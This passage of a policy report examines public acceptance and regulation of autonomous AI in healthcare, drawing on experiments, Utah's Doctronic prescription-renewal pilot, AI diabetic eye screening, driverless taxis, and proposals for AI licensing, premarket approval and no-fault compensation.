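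**Approval.** In the American experiment described by Michigan Medicine, formal approval made AI systems more popular, but participants said they based their choices mainly on the system's performance and a clinician's involvement. An approval label may matter most when people have no accuracy figures, because they can then use it as a rough guide to performance. In the 2020 experiment on hypothetical vaccines, full approval increased acceptance only slightly more than emergency authorization did, but having any approval rather than none could matter much more, for vaccines or for AI.

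**Endorsement.** According to NYU Stern's *Patients Are Resistant to Medical AI and Prefer Human Medical Providers*, resistance in the experiments by Longoni and colleagues disappeared when a physician gave additional input. A doctor who reviews a patient's result both vouches for the AI and checks it, so this finding, though often taken as evidence for endorsement, doesn't isolate its effect. With an autonomous system, doctors can only vouch for the AI, by recommending it in advance. A trial like the Czech one on vaccines could measure the effect of that recommendation separately.

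The closest evidence on whether a right to appeal would make people more willing to accept AI decisions comes from *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. This suggests that a modest right to intervene could make a large difference. But changing a forecast beforehand is easier than appealing a decision that has already taken effect, and a patient may not know that she has grounds for an appeal. Being able to reach a human quickly is probably closer than a right to appeal to what participants in these experiments had.

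### Who gets the blame

When a doctor uses AI and something goes wrong, people can blame the doctor, as the largest group of Britons said they would. If no human made the decision, some of the blame may disappear instead of passing to the company or hospital. In *Algorithmic discrimination causes less moral outrage than human discrimination* (2023), Bigman, Gray and colleagues described to participants companies whose hiring discriminated by sex. People were less outraged when an algorithm, rather than a person, had made the decisions. They were also less likely to hold the company responsible or legally liable, mainly because they did not think an algorithm could be prejudiced.

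People seldom suspect a doctor of harming a patient out of prejudice or malice, so the reduction in blame might be smaller for medical errors. In their earlier study, Bigman and Gray also asked how much compensation the victims' families deserved when a human or a machine had made the fatal decision, but reported that the effects were less clear than they had hoped.

Blame also depends on how people picture the machine. In experiments with moral dilemmas, people held a mechanical-looking robot to different standards from a human, but judged a humanlike robot much as they judged a human. Medical software usually has no body, so neither result applies easily to it.

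Less blame could make acceptance more stable after a failure, because outrage helps turn an error into a scandal. It could also hurt patients, since a jury that finds nobody at fault may award an injured person nothing. No-fault compensation would avoid that problem.

### Does one error count against all AI?

In the experiments by Roberts and colleagues described earlier, people generalized from one person's bad behavior to the next person, but not from one algorithm to another. *Algorithmic Transference* (2023), by Longoni, Luca Cian and Ellie Kyung, found the opposite in 13 experiments on government services. People generalized more from one algorithm's failure to other algorithms than from one official's failure to other officials. They also saw algorithms as more similar to each other than people are.

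Roberts and colleagues studied partners that treated participants badly, while Longoni and colleagues studied systems that did a job badly. Most medical errors are closer to the second kind of failure, so I expect a serious error by one medical AI system to damage the reputation of others. Eiser and White's participants also lost some trust in doctors in general after one doctor's misjudgment, so this effect differs between AI and doctors only in degree.

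Some of this generalization is reasonable. If a hospital's software misreads a scan, every other hospital running the same version has the same flaw, whereas one careless doctor reveals little about her colleagues. That error is a weaker reason to reject a different company's system, built from different data. Patients who don't know which system their clinic uses cannot make this distinction.

### What short experiments leave out

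Most of these experiments involved small stakes or none. Bigman and Gray asked online participants to imagine a death and paid them 20 or 30 cents. In the first admissions experiment, people would have earned an average of only 40 cents more by betting on the model than by betting on themselves. Real stakes could increase aversion, because a frightened patient may want to talk to a person. They could also reduce it, because she has more reason to choose the most accurate option. Aversion shrinks in more realistic studies, which is some evidence that real stakes reduce it, but few realistic studies put anyone's health at risk.

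The experiments also usually make the human and the AI equally available. In practice, a patient may have to choose between AI today and a doctor in three weeks, or may have no choice. Qin and colleagues found a stronger preference for AI when separate groups judged AI and humans than when the same people judged both. Patients who meet an AI system without a doctor to compare it with may therefore object less than many experiments imply.

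However, the same meta-analysis found that the preference for AI was stronger in what people said than in what they did. People may also use AI but cooperate with it less. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Healthcare's AI problem isn't technology, it's trust* reports that people who believed they were describing their symptoms to AI gave less useful descriptions. The effect was moderate, but it could make even a good system less accurate, and a clinic that counted only completed consultations would miss it.

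Finally, a 20-minute session cannot show what happens after months of use. A patient whose prescriptions have renewed correctly ten times may stop thinking about who approves them, and she may mind a later error less than she would have minded one on the first day. The decline in aversion over the years may reflect such habituation. But AI also improved greatly over the same period, and researchers tested different systems on different people, so only studies that follow the same patients over time could separate these explanations.

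## Autonomous AI in use: prescriptions, eye screening and driverless cars

Few AI systems can make decisions that affect people's safety without a person approving each one. A prescription service in Utah, a test for diabetic eye disease, and driverless taxis are among the best documented. Unlike surveys, their records show what people do.

### How Utah's prescription pilot works

Since December 2025, Utah residents have been able to ask an AI chatbot made by Doctronic to renew their prescriptions. State officials signed an agreement with the company in October 2025 but did not announce it until January 6, 2026, after the system went live (Deseret News, 2026). The Utah Department of Commerce's announcement, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), called the program the first state-approved one of its kind in the country.

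A patient proves her identity, photographs her pill bottle or its label, and answers questions about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in her health. The system also checks a national pharmacy database. If it finds no problem, it can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the case to a doctor. The patient can also ask for a doctor at any point. The system covers about 190 drugs, including antidepressants, birth control and blood thinners, but no controlled substances. It cannot start a new drug or change a dose.

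Utah law reserves prescribing for licensed professionals. In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the state's licensing division promised not to enforce that rule against these renewals. It also waived some telehealth rules, including a duty to keep medical records and give patients access to them. It agreed not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal the AI had authorized. Federal law and privacy law still applied, and patients kept their right to sue.

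The agreement reduces doctors' review in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor checks every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a doctor checks every renewal afterwards. From then on, doctors review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month. The state later made the first phase stricter, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Each group of drugs must now reach 250 prescriptions and get officials' approval before it can move to the second phase.

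In the first phase, a doctor approves each renewal, so the system is advisory. The pilot was still in that phase after seven months, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The published results therefore describe a supervised system, though people often cite them as evidence about an autonomous one. The agreement ran until October 2026, and any extension needed a new decision by the state.

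### The first five months of results

In the first five months, the system recommended renewal for 72 percent of requests and sent the other 28 percent to a doctor. The first doctor to review the recommended renewals agreed with 91 percent of them and asked for more information about the rest, which a second doctor then reviewed. At least one of the two doctors thought renewal was appropriate in 97 percent of the recommended renewals. Reviewers judged that 69 percent of the escalated cases had needed a doctor and that escalating the others was overly cautious.

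Doctronic's own physicians did this reviewing, and the sample was small. The 97 percent figure is also generous, because the second doctor saw only renewals that the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. According to the state's slides for the licensing board, State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, which is a fairer standard than perfect agreement. But the Utah Department of Commerce set a higher standard for Legion Health, which has a similar pilot for psychiatric drugs. It requires more than 98 percent agreement in the first phase and more than 99 percent in the second. Doctronic's first reviewers agreed with the AI much less often than that, though the two pilots cover different drugs and may count agreement differently.

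Agreement with the reviewers is also a limited measure of safety, because they judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a symptom, the reviewers might have missed the problem too.

About three months after the launch, the state reported in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it had heard of no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had done its own analyses of cases in which the AI and doctors disagreed, and told the state that it rated none as worse than a minor-to-moderate risk. The state also said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. A small pilot could easily miss a harm as rare as the fatal anemia that chloramphenicol caused.

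There is even less evidence on patients' acceptance. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that repeat use was "off the charts", but he gave no figure. In the second phase, the company must report how often patients ask for a human, which should be a better measure. Most people say in surveys that they want a doctor to check the AI's decisions, and the company's reports would show how many ask for one when doing so may mean a longer wait.

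### Doctors' objections

Organized medicine objected from the start. In January the head of the American Medical Association, John Whyte, told Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions without proper physician oversight put patients at risk. On April 20, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the program immediately. The signers argued that each renewal requires a fresh clinical judgment and complained that the board had learned of the program only after it had started.

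Its chair, the family physician Alan Smith, gave an example in Perrone (2026), *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*. A patient on a blood thinner may develop a stomach ulcer, and the drug that was safe six months earlier could then cause dangerous bleeding.

State officials refused to suspend the pilot. In their April 21 reply, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), they pointed out that a doctor still reviewed every renewal and that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch. They described the board's role as advisory and reprimanded its members for writing the letter outside a public meeting.

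National groups then sided with the board but asked for different things. The consumer group Public Citizen supported suspension, warning that busy doctors might approve the AI's recommendations without really checking them. It also wanted companies to keep records of what information the system had, what it recommended and how a clinician responded. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine doctors and medical students, did not ask the state to stop the supervised phase. It opposed any move to autonomous renewals without independently validated evidence that they were safe, and said agreement between the AI and its reviewers alone would not show this.

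Supporters of the pilot question the doctors' motives. Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that promotes AI licensing laws, told Perrone that doctors resist mainly because they fear for their jobs and income. Doctors do have a financial interest in renewals, as smallpox inoculators did in inoculation when they opposed Jenner's vaccine. But the college's demand for independent evidence would be reasonable whoever made it. Before the launch, Doctronic's main published evidence was its own scientists' study of 500 telehealth visits, in which the AI's leading diagnosis matched the doctor's in 81 percent of cases. The study did not test decisions about whether a patient should stay on a drug.

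A better argument for the pilot is that ordinary renewals are often careless too. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the state's AI office noted that covering doctors often approve refill requests with little individual review, and that pharmacists in most states can supply an emergency refill from dispensing records alone. By one estimate, 22 percent of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, so for some the alternative to an AI renewal may be no medicine. The office also conceded to critics that a pharmacy database lacks recent blood tests and doctors' notes, which matter most in the long-term illnesses the pilot treats. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their health records or take a free telehealth visit, but not require them to do either.

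### What the objections changed

The pilot continued under changed rules. The state began an independent review of Doctronic's data. In March, Michelle Mello of Stanford had criticized the lack of plans for such a review, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The board and the AI office set up a joint working group that now comments on new proposals. Doctronic can no longer renew flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, or butalbital, a headache drug.

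Patients' legal recourse probably improved most. Doctronic's terms of service had said the company could not be held liable for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The state's memo proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for prescription renewals. Participating companies must now carry insurance that covers harm from AI, or insure themselves, and may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm. No court has yet decided who is liable when an AI system renews the wrong prescription.

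A gap remains in professional discipline. The state says a licensed doctor is responsible for every prescription and the usual licensing standards still apply. But under the original agreement, the licensing division would not discipline a doctor who had only allowed her name to be used on the renewal and had no contact with the patient. An injured patient could sue the company, but it's possible that no doctor would be disciplined.

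By October 2026 Utah had moved beyond renewals. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes a pilot in which Nolla Health's system issues first prescriptions for acne creams. A doctor approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the system prescribes by itself and a doctor reviews its decisions daily. The state had also approved August AI to renew prescriptions and Expect Fitness to plan pelvic floor therapy, though neither had begun. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that two of the state's major health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had joined the experiment. Professional bodies, however, still objected to the program's direction.

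The FDA has largely stayed out of the dispute. It told Perrone that it had not authorized any AI chatbot, and Doctronic would not say whether it had asked the FDA for permission. Law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, so Nolla's system may still need FDA review as a medical device.

### The eye test that few clinics use

The history of AI eye screening is almost the reverse. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels at the back of the eye. It can cause blindness, but a patient may notice nothing while it is still easy to treat. Doctors therefore recommend regular eye exams for people with diabetes, but many skip them.

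In April 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, a system from an Iowa company founded by the ophthalmologist Michael Abràmoff. A clinic worker photographs the patient's eyes, and the software recommends either a visit to a specialist or another test in a year. No doctor has to interpret the pictures. The company is now called Digital Diagnostics, and the product is called LumineticsCore.

The FDA had evidence from a trial in the kind of clinic that would use the test. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff and colleagues, 2018) reports on 900 people with diabetes recruited at ten sites. The trial compared the system's results with those of an expert reading center, which had more detailed images. The system detected 173 of the 198 patients with more than mild disease (87 percent) and cleared 556 of the 621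 without it (90 percent). It missed 25 patients who needed a specialist and referred 65 who did not.

The product also had the endorsement and recourse that Doctronic lacked at its launch. The company accepted liability for the system's errors and carried malpractice insurance. In 2019 the American Medical Association adopted a policy that developers of autonomous AI should accept this liability. The American Diabetes Association's 2020 standards of care recognized FDA-authorized AI systems as an alternative to traditional screening. In 2021 American doctors gained a billing code for the test, and Medicare set a national payment rate the next year.

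Few clinics adopted AI tests for diabetic retinopathy. In *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (2023), Wu and colleagues found only about 15,000 claims for these tests between 2018 and mid-2023, when almost 30 million Americans had diagnosed diabetes. Even allowing for the insurers and unbilled tests missing from the database, the share of these patients who were tested must have been tiny, though use has probably grown since.

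Patients' reluctance is unlikely to be the main reason. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomized trial with 164 young people with diabetes. Everyone offered the AI test during a diabetes appointment completed it. In the other group, which received a referral to an eye doctor and some education, 22 percent completed an exam within six months. All the families had agreed to join a study, so they may have been unusually willing, but the difference is very large.

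The clinic decides whether to adopt the test, and it has to buy a camera, train staff and find time in a busy day. It gets a modest payment for each test, but most of the benefit goes to patients who keep their sight years later and to whoever would have paid for their care. Antisepsis spread slowly for similar reasons. Wu and colleagues found that medical AI was used more in wealthier, urban areas with academic hospitals, which suggests that a clinic's resources affect adoption. The test also covers fewer diseases than a specialist, who can check for glaucoma and other conditions that the software was not built to find.

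### Cruise and the cost of concealment

Driverless taxis spread faster, despite much more public conflict. In August 2023 California allowed Cruise and Waymo to sell driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour, although city officials had objected. The fire chief said driverless cars had interfered with her crews 55 times that year.

On October 2, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries, and the human driver fled.

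Cruise's conduct afterwards turned the accident into a scandal. Employees told reporters and officials about the first collision but did not volunteer that the car had dragged the woman. They played a video of the whole event in meetings with regulators, but a law firm hired by Cruise later found that poor internet connections had probably kept some officials from seeing the dragging. The firm blamed bad leadership and an adversarial attitude toward regulators, but did not find that employees had intended to deceive regulators.

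California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented their safety. Cruise then stopped driverless service nationwide, and its chief executive resigned. In 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors to filing a false report about the crash, and it paid a $500,000 fine. News reports put its settlement with the injured woman at more than $8 million. General Motors, its owner, stopped funding the taxi business that December, citing the cost and the competition.

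The outcome fits Eiser and White's findings on concealed failures. But regulators, not passengers, stopped the service, so the case is weak evidence of how the public would have reacted.

### Waymo's record

Polls suggest that the crash did little lasting damage to opinion of driverless cars in general. The motoring organization AAA asks American drivers each year whether they would be afraid to ride in one. In early 2023, before the crash, 68 percent said yes, compared with 66 percent in early 2024 and 61 percent in 2025. Fear was already high before the crash, which left less room for it to rise. In San Francisco, where residents saw the cars every day, support for robotaxis rose from 44 percent in September 2023 to 67 percent in July 2025, according to polls by GrowSF, a local political group that favors the cars.

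Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, kept its permits and expanded. It gave about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and more than half a million by November 2026. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that, in the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars were in 82 percent fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers.

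Waymo chose the comparison, but an earlier study of insurance claims that it conducted with the insurer Swiss Re also found large reductions. The evidence on deaths is weaker. American drivers are involved in a little over one death per 100 million miles, so even 270 million miles would produce only about three deaths at the human rate, too few for a reliable comparison.

Waymo has also had visible failures. In late 2025 it recalled its software after cars illegally passed stopped school buses. On November 11, 2026, California barred its driverless cars from freeways because several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt. It paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but kept operating on city streets. By the end of the month it had issued two more recalls,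 one of which had no fix yet, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

Driverless cars can therefore have a good safety record and still make strange and alarming errors. People would think a human driver who tried to get around a police roadblock was reckless or drunk, and they may judge the software the same way even if it crashes less often than people do. It is too early to tell whether the freeway ban has affected ridership.

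Ridership measures acceptance only among people who choose to ride. Pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers share the road with driverless cars without choosing to, as did the woman Cruise injured. Those who object can complain to officials or vote, but they cannot opt out. In February 2024 a crowd in San Francisco's Chinatown set fire to an empty Waymo car, though this was an extreme act by a few people and not a measure of local opinion. The best argument for the cars also concerns bystanders, who benefit if the cars crash less.

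### Comparing the three

| | Prescription renewals in Utah | AI eye screening | Driverless taxis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible failures | No serious harm reported in the first three months | No major scandal | Cruise's 2023 crash; Waymo's freeway errors and recalls |
| Regulation | State waived its rules for a limited pilot | FDA authorization after a trial | State permits; federal recalls, but no federal premarket approval |
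| Endorsement | Licensing board and medical groups objected; two health systems joined | Included in diabetes care standards | No equivalent profession; San Francisco's fire chief objected |
| Recourse | Patients can request a doctor, complain or sue | Maker accepts liability; patients can see a specialist | Injured people can sue; bystanders cannot opt out |
| Use | Small, supervised pilot | About 15,000 claims by mid-2023 | More than 500,000 Waymo rides a week |

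The eye test had the strongest approval, endorsement and recourse of the three, but it spread slowly. Driverless taxis spread quickly wherever companies could offer them, despite having the worst publicity and the least professional support. Approval and endorsement may make a technology acceptable without giving anyone a strong reason to adopt it. A passenger can order a taxi herself and judge the ride at once, whereas a patient can take the eye test only if her clinic has bought the equipment. Money also matters, since Alphabet could afford to run Waymo at a loss for years and a small medical company could not.

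Doctronic resembles the taxis in this respect, because patients can use it without waiting for a clinic to adopt it and can see that it saves them a visit. They cannot easily tell whether a prescription renewal was safe, so demand could grow well before anyone knows how often the system makes a serious mistake, as happened with chloramphenicol.

Cruise's failure did not hurt Waymo the way experiments on government algorithms would predict. Riders could easily tell the companies apart because each car carried its company's name, and regulators punished only Cruise, which had misled them. Patients will often find it harder to tell one medical AI system from another.

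## Arguments for and against reasoning from medicine to AI

People who apply medical history to AI policy draw different lessons from it. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating the most capable general-purpose models, opens with the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths of 1937 and suggests that the United States may now be in a similar quiet period before a disaster. It argues that a regulator should judge a dangerous product before anyone can sell it. *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), the Cicero Institute's model bill for state legislatures, argues that medicine has advanced through supervised use and never by "freezing practice until certainty exists", and cites telemedicine and nurse practitioners as precedents. Others, mostly lawyers, look to how some countries compensate people injured by vaccines.

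### Premarket approval

*Certified Safe* bases its scheme mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies new aircraft designs. A company would need permission before training a model with more than a set amount of computing power. Permission would depend on the company's security measures and its estimates of what the model could do. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the company would plan experiments to show that the model met each one. If the model passed, the regulator would set conditions on its use and keep monitoring it.

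Approval is meant to earn customers' trust by requiring a company, which knows far more about its model than they do, to show its evidence to someone qualified to judge it. People also have less reason to avoid every product if they know that the worst ones never reach the market. According to the proposal, however, regulators still need a complete list of requirements and reliable experiments to test them. A general-purpose model has no single use to test, unlike a drug, which researchers can test by counting deaths and recoveries among patients with one disease.

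Other proposals would introduce approval gradually. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would first make companies notify the government of large training runs, then require risk assessments, and perhaps eventually require permission, as regulators already do for rocket launches. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that the procedures involved would protect developers' legal rights even if American courts treated a model's output as protected speech.

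American policy has moved toward something less open than drug approval. In May 2026 a White House adviser compared a planned executive order on AI to the FDA. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) reports that the leaked draft was voluntary and ruled out mandatory licensing, and that President Trump still called off the signing because the order "could have been a blocker". The draft assigned testing to the National Security Agency, which would have kept its evaluations secret. Görgen points out that the FDA publishes its evaluations and that companies can challenge its decisions in court.

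Londoño (2026), a critic of FDA-style approval, reaches a similar conclusion in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*. The White House issued an order in June that set up voluntary evaluations, then used export controls against the AI company Anthropic, which had to withdraw its Claude Fable model for weeks. Londoño argues that this was worse than formal approval because the government published no standard and offered no appeal. Secret reviews might prevent some disasters, but they are unlikely to reassure people who never learn what the reviewers found.

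Two draft bills from the fall of 2026 would let the government block AI models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would also impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. Anthropic's own draft would allow a block only if a model posed an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people, according to *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (The News International, 2026). Anthropic's rule is much weaker than premarket approval, since a prescribing system that injured a few patients a month would probably fall below the threshold.

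### Licensing AI as a clinician

Approving a whole model also does little to show how well it treats patients. The health economist Alon Bergman told Penn LDI, a research institute at the University of Pennsylvania, that clinical risk depends on where and how people use a model. He and two physicians, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel, proposed an alternative in *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*, which the medical journal JAMA published in April 2026.

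Bergman's example is an AI system that provides primary care in a rural clinic. It would first have to match or beat the median recent human candidate on all three parts of the US medical licensing exam, and on any relevant specialty exams. It would then work under supervision, like a doctor in residency, while clinicians reviewed its cases. If it did well, it would receive a license for defined tasks in that setting. It might, for example, be allowed to take patients' histories and recommend next steps, but not to prescribe without a clinician. The license would last a year or two, and a new federal office, funded by developers' fees, would oversee the system.

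Bressman, Shachar and Stern had made a similar proposal with Ateev Mehrotra in *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (2025). According to Penn LDI's summary, they compare AI's fabricated answers and drifting performance to the quack remedies and uneven medical training of the late nineteenth century, which licensing helped to control. They propose a licensing board that would take complaints and could put a system on probation, require changes or revoke its license. The board would also keep a public database of disciplined models. Developers would become liable as their systems gained autonomy, starting with low-risk tasks, while the supervising clinician and institution would be liable for higher-risk ones.

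Licensing is meant to build trust in software the way it builds trust in a new doctor. Patients let a stranger treat them because other people have tested her, watched her work and can stop her from practicing. The licensing scheme would apply the same checks to software and expand what it is allowed to do only as evidence accumulated.

The exam is the least convincing part because a passing score is weaker evidence about an AI system than about a person. A person who passes has also spent years around patients, so her score is a sign of much that the exam does not test. *What Would It Take For AI To Prescribe Medications Without Human Supervision?* (Mesko, 2026) calls for studies that follow patients forward in time and count prescribing errors, drug interactions and injuries. The supervised period could supply some of this evidence, but good results in one clinic may not carry over to another.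 Bergman himself cites the Epic Sepsis Model, a hospital warning system, as proof that a vendor's favorable reports do not guarantee good performance on a hospital's own patients.

A system can also be licensed under much looser rules, and patients who heard only that it was licensed would not know which rules applied. The Cicero Institute bill would let companies operate provisionally for two years, give the state 90 days to decide on a complete application, and presume that an AI service was allowed unless someone identified a specific risk. It would require insurance, require that patients be told when AI was treating them, and preserve their right to human review, but it would limit damages for pain and suffering during the provisional period.

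Representative David Schweikert, an Arizona Republican, introduced H.R. 238, a federal bill that deals only with prescribing, on January 7, 2025. The bill, the *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), would let an AI system qualify as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs if the state authorized it and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorized it. Clearance is a lower standard than approval, because a manufacturer can often get it by showing that its device is similar to one already on sale. The bill relies on these two permissions to make AI prescribing trustworthy and would not create a new program to supervise it.

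The bill has not advanced. Legisletter's *H.R. 238* listed no cosponsors in April 2026, and in August Modern Action still listed the bill's referral to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce as the latest action. The bill will expire if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

### No-fault compensation for AI injuries

Holm, Stanton and Bartlett (2021) explain in *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* why negligence law fits AI badly. An injured patient may have to work out whether the doctor, the hospital or the developer was at fault, and nobody may be able to explain why the system erred. They imagine two AI systems that each detect 97 percent of cases of a dangerous cancer but miss different patients. A patient seriously harmed because one system missed her cancer cannot prove negligence by showing that the other would have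 caught it, since both systems are good and perhaps nobody did anything wrong.

Under a no-fault scheme, a patient would need to show only that the outcome was unexpected and harmful. Holm and colleagues discuss only AI that advises doctors, but their argument seems stronger for autonomous systems, where there is no doctor whose judgment a court could examine.

*Bridging Liability Gaps in the Age of AI* (Tran, 2025) proposes a state-backed fund, modeled on vaccine injury compensation, for people injured in regulatory sandboxes. These are supervised trials, like Utah's, in which the government waives some rules. Tran argues that a state that designs and supervises such a trial helps create the risk, so it should help pay for the injuries. The fund is meant to earn trust by assuring people in advance that they can get help without a long lawsuit. Tran does not test whether it would have this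 effect, and the evidence from vaccines does not settle the question either.

Compensation could also make developers less careful, because someone else would pay for their mistakes. Holm and colleagues suggest letting the fund recover its money from the makers of faulty systems. Logue's *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* instead proposes making manufacturers and the organizations that deploy AI pay for all the physical injuries it causes, whether or not they were at fault. That would preserve their incentive to prevent injuries, but small companies might not be able to afford the liability.

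Deciding what counts as an injury would be harder for AI than it is for vaccines. A vaccinated child was healthy beforehand, whereas a patient whose cancer an AI system missed was already ill. Someone would have to estimate how much better she would have done with an earlier diagnosis. New Zealand's no-fault scheme, in place since 1974, pays for treatment injuries that are not a necessary part or ordinary consequence of the treatment. That test would be fairly easy to apply to a wrong prescription but harder to apply to a missed tumor.

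### The missing failures

All three proposals depend on medicine being a good guide to AI, but the five technologies in this history all survived. Studying only survivors makes recovery from scandal look more likely than it is, and doctors' enthusiasm look wiser than it was. The sample leaves out failures such as lobotomy, an operation that cut connections in the brain's frontal lobes to treat mental illness.

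The Portuguese neurologist Egas Moniz introduced lobotomy in 1935. He soon reported that seven of his first 20 patients had recovered and seven had improved, but he had followed them only briefly and had no comparison group. In the United States, Walter Freeman promoted a version done through the eye socket that took only minutes. Newspapers praised it, and Moniz shared a Nobel Prize in 1949. American doctors performed about 40,000 lobotomies. Some patients died, and many others became passive or childlike.

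Lobotomy had some of the strongest professional endorsement in medicine. Its patients had almost no recourse, since many were in institutions and relatives or doctors consented for them. Its failures were hard to see, because a crowded hospital could count a quiet patient as a success. The operation declined quickly after the antipsychotic drug chlorpromazine became available in 1954, so this substitute probably did more to end lobotomy than public outrage did.

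This objection mainly weakens the case for relying on professional endorsement. Doctors' support can help explain why people accept a technology, but it doesn't show whether they are right to. An AI system that saved clinics time could win similar support while harming patients in ways nobody measured.

Survivorship bias matters less for evidence about what raises or lowers uptake. Use of chloroform, chloramphenicol and compulsory sickle cell screening declined even though anesthesia, antibiotics and genetic testing survived. The studies of Pakistan and central Africa compared more and less affected places, so their findings do not depend on vaccines having eventually succeeded. But the recoveries in the record, such as that of polio vaccination after the Cutter incident, may still be more complete than those of a typical technology.

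### Products that change after approval

A drug's active ingredient stays the same after approval, while a company can change its AI system overnight. Evidence about the version a regulator tested may not apply to the one a patient encounters a year later. This weakens regulation most, but it also weakens endorsement, since a doctor may have recommended a version that no longer exists.

Vaccines are a partial counterexample because batches can differ. The Cutter incident showed that a vaccine could pass a large trial and still be dangerous in some later batches, and regulators responded by checking each batch more strictly. Manufacturers also deliberately change flu vaccines, replacing the strains in most years. Regulators accept the new version without another large trial because the manufacturing method stays the same.

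The same blood sample can produce a different genetic test result years later, because laboratories classify many variants as uncertain and then reclassify them as evidence accumulates. A woman might have surgery because of a variant that her laboratory later decides is harmless.

Both comparisons have limits. A laboratory can check a new batch of vaccine for differences because it is supposed to match the last one, whereas an AI update is supposed to change how the system behaves, and improving it at one task may make it worse at another. A laboratory that reclassifies a genetic variant usually changes one interpretation at a time, and specialists can review the evidence for it.

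The objection is therefore convincing against a single permanent approval, but not against regulation in general. The FDA already authorizes some planned updates to AI medical devices in advance. Bressman and colleagues also propose rerunning updated tests every year. A bad update could still go undetected for months between yearly tests, so the regulator would need to know about important changes when they happen.

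### One error, many patients

Suppose doctors and an AI system both make one harmful mistake in every 10,000 prescription renewals. Over 10 million renewals, each would harm about 1,000 people. The doctors' mistakes would have many unrelated causes, so their total would probably be similar the next year. But if an update made the AI system overlook a dangerous combination of drugs involved in 0.5 percent of renewals, it would make the same mistake in 50,000 of the 10 million renewals.

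Past medical failures may understate how large and sudden a visible failure of AI could be. But the closest precedent, the Cutter polio vaccine incident, suggests that such a failure could also be easier to trace and correct. Officials traced the harm quickly because the cases had a common cause. A company can withdraw faulty software even faster than a vaccine, whereas nobody can correct thousands of careless doctors at once.

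Repeated errors may also be easier to sue over. Holm and colleagues think product liability claims are more promising when a system consistently misjudges an identifiable type of patient, because that suggests a defect in the product. Using a system widely could therefore make its failures worse while also giving patients stronger legal recourse.

These advantages depend on someone noticing the error. Holm and colleagues describe an American algorithm for allocating healthcare that made Black patients much less likely to be referred for treatment than equally sick white patients. No patient could have discovered this from her own case, so finding it took a comparison of many patients. The same would be true of most errors that deny people care instead of giving them the wrong drug.

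### Doctors who may lose work

Ether and antibiotics made doctors more useful, whereas autonomous AI may do some of their work in their place. Bergman considers this an advantage. He told Penn LDI that helping existing clinicians work faster cannot make up for a shortage of tens of thousands of physicians, so only systems that need little or no supervision can expand care enough.

This weakens professional endorsement because doctors may be less willing to give it, and patients cannot easily tell whether doctors who refuse are protecting them or their own jobs. The Cicero Institute bill assumes that self-interest is a serious danger. Its summary calls for a two-thirds vote on any rule restricting what AI may do, but the bill's text makes the board advisory and gives final authority to a state official. Only four of the board's nine members would be licensed clinicians.

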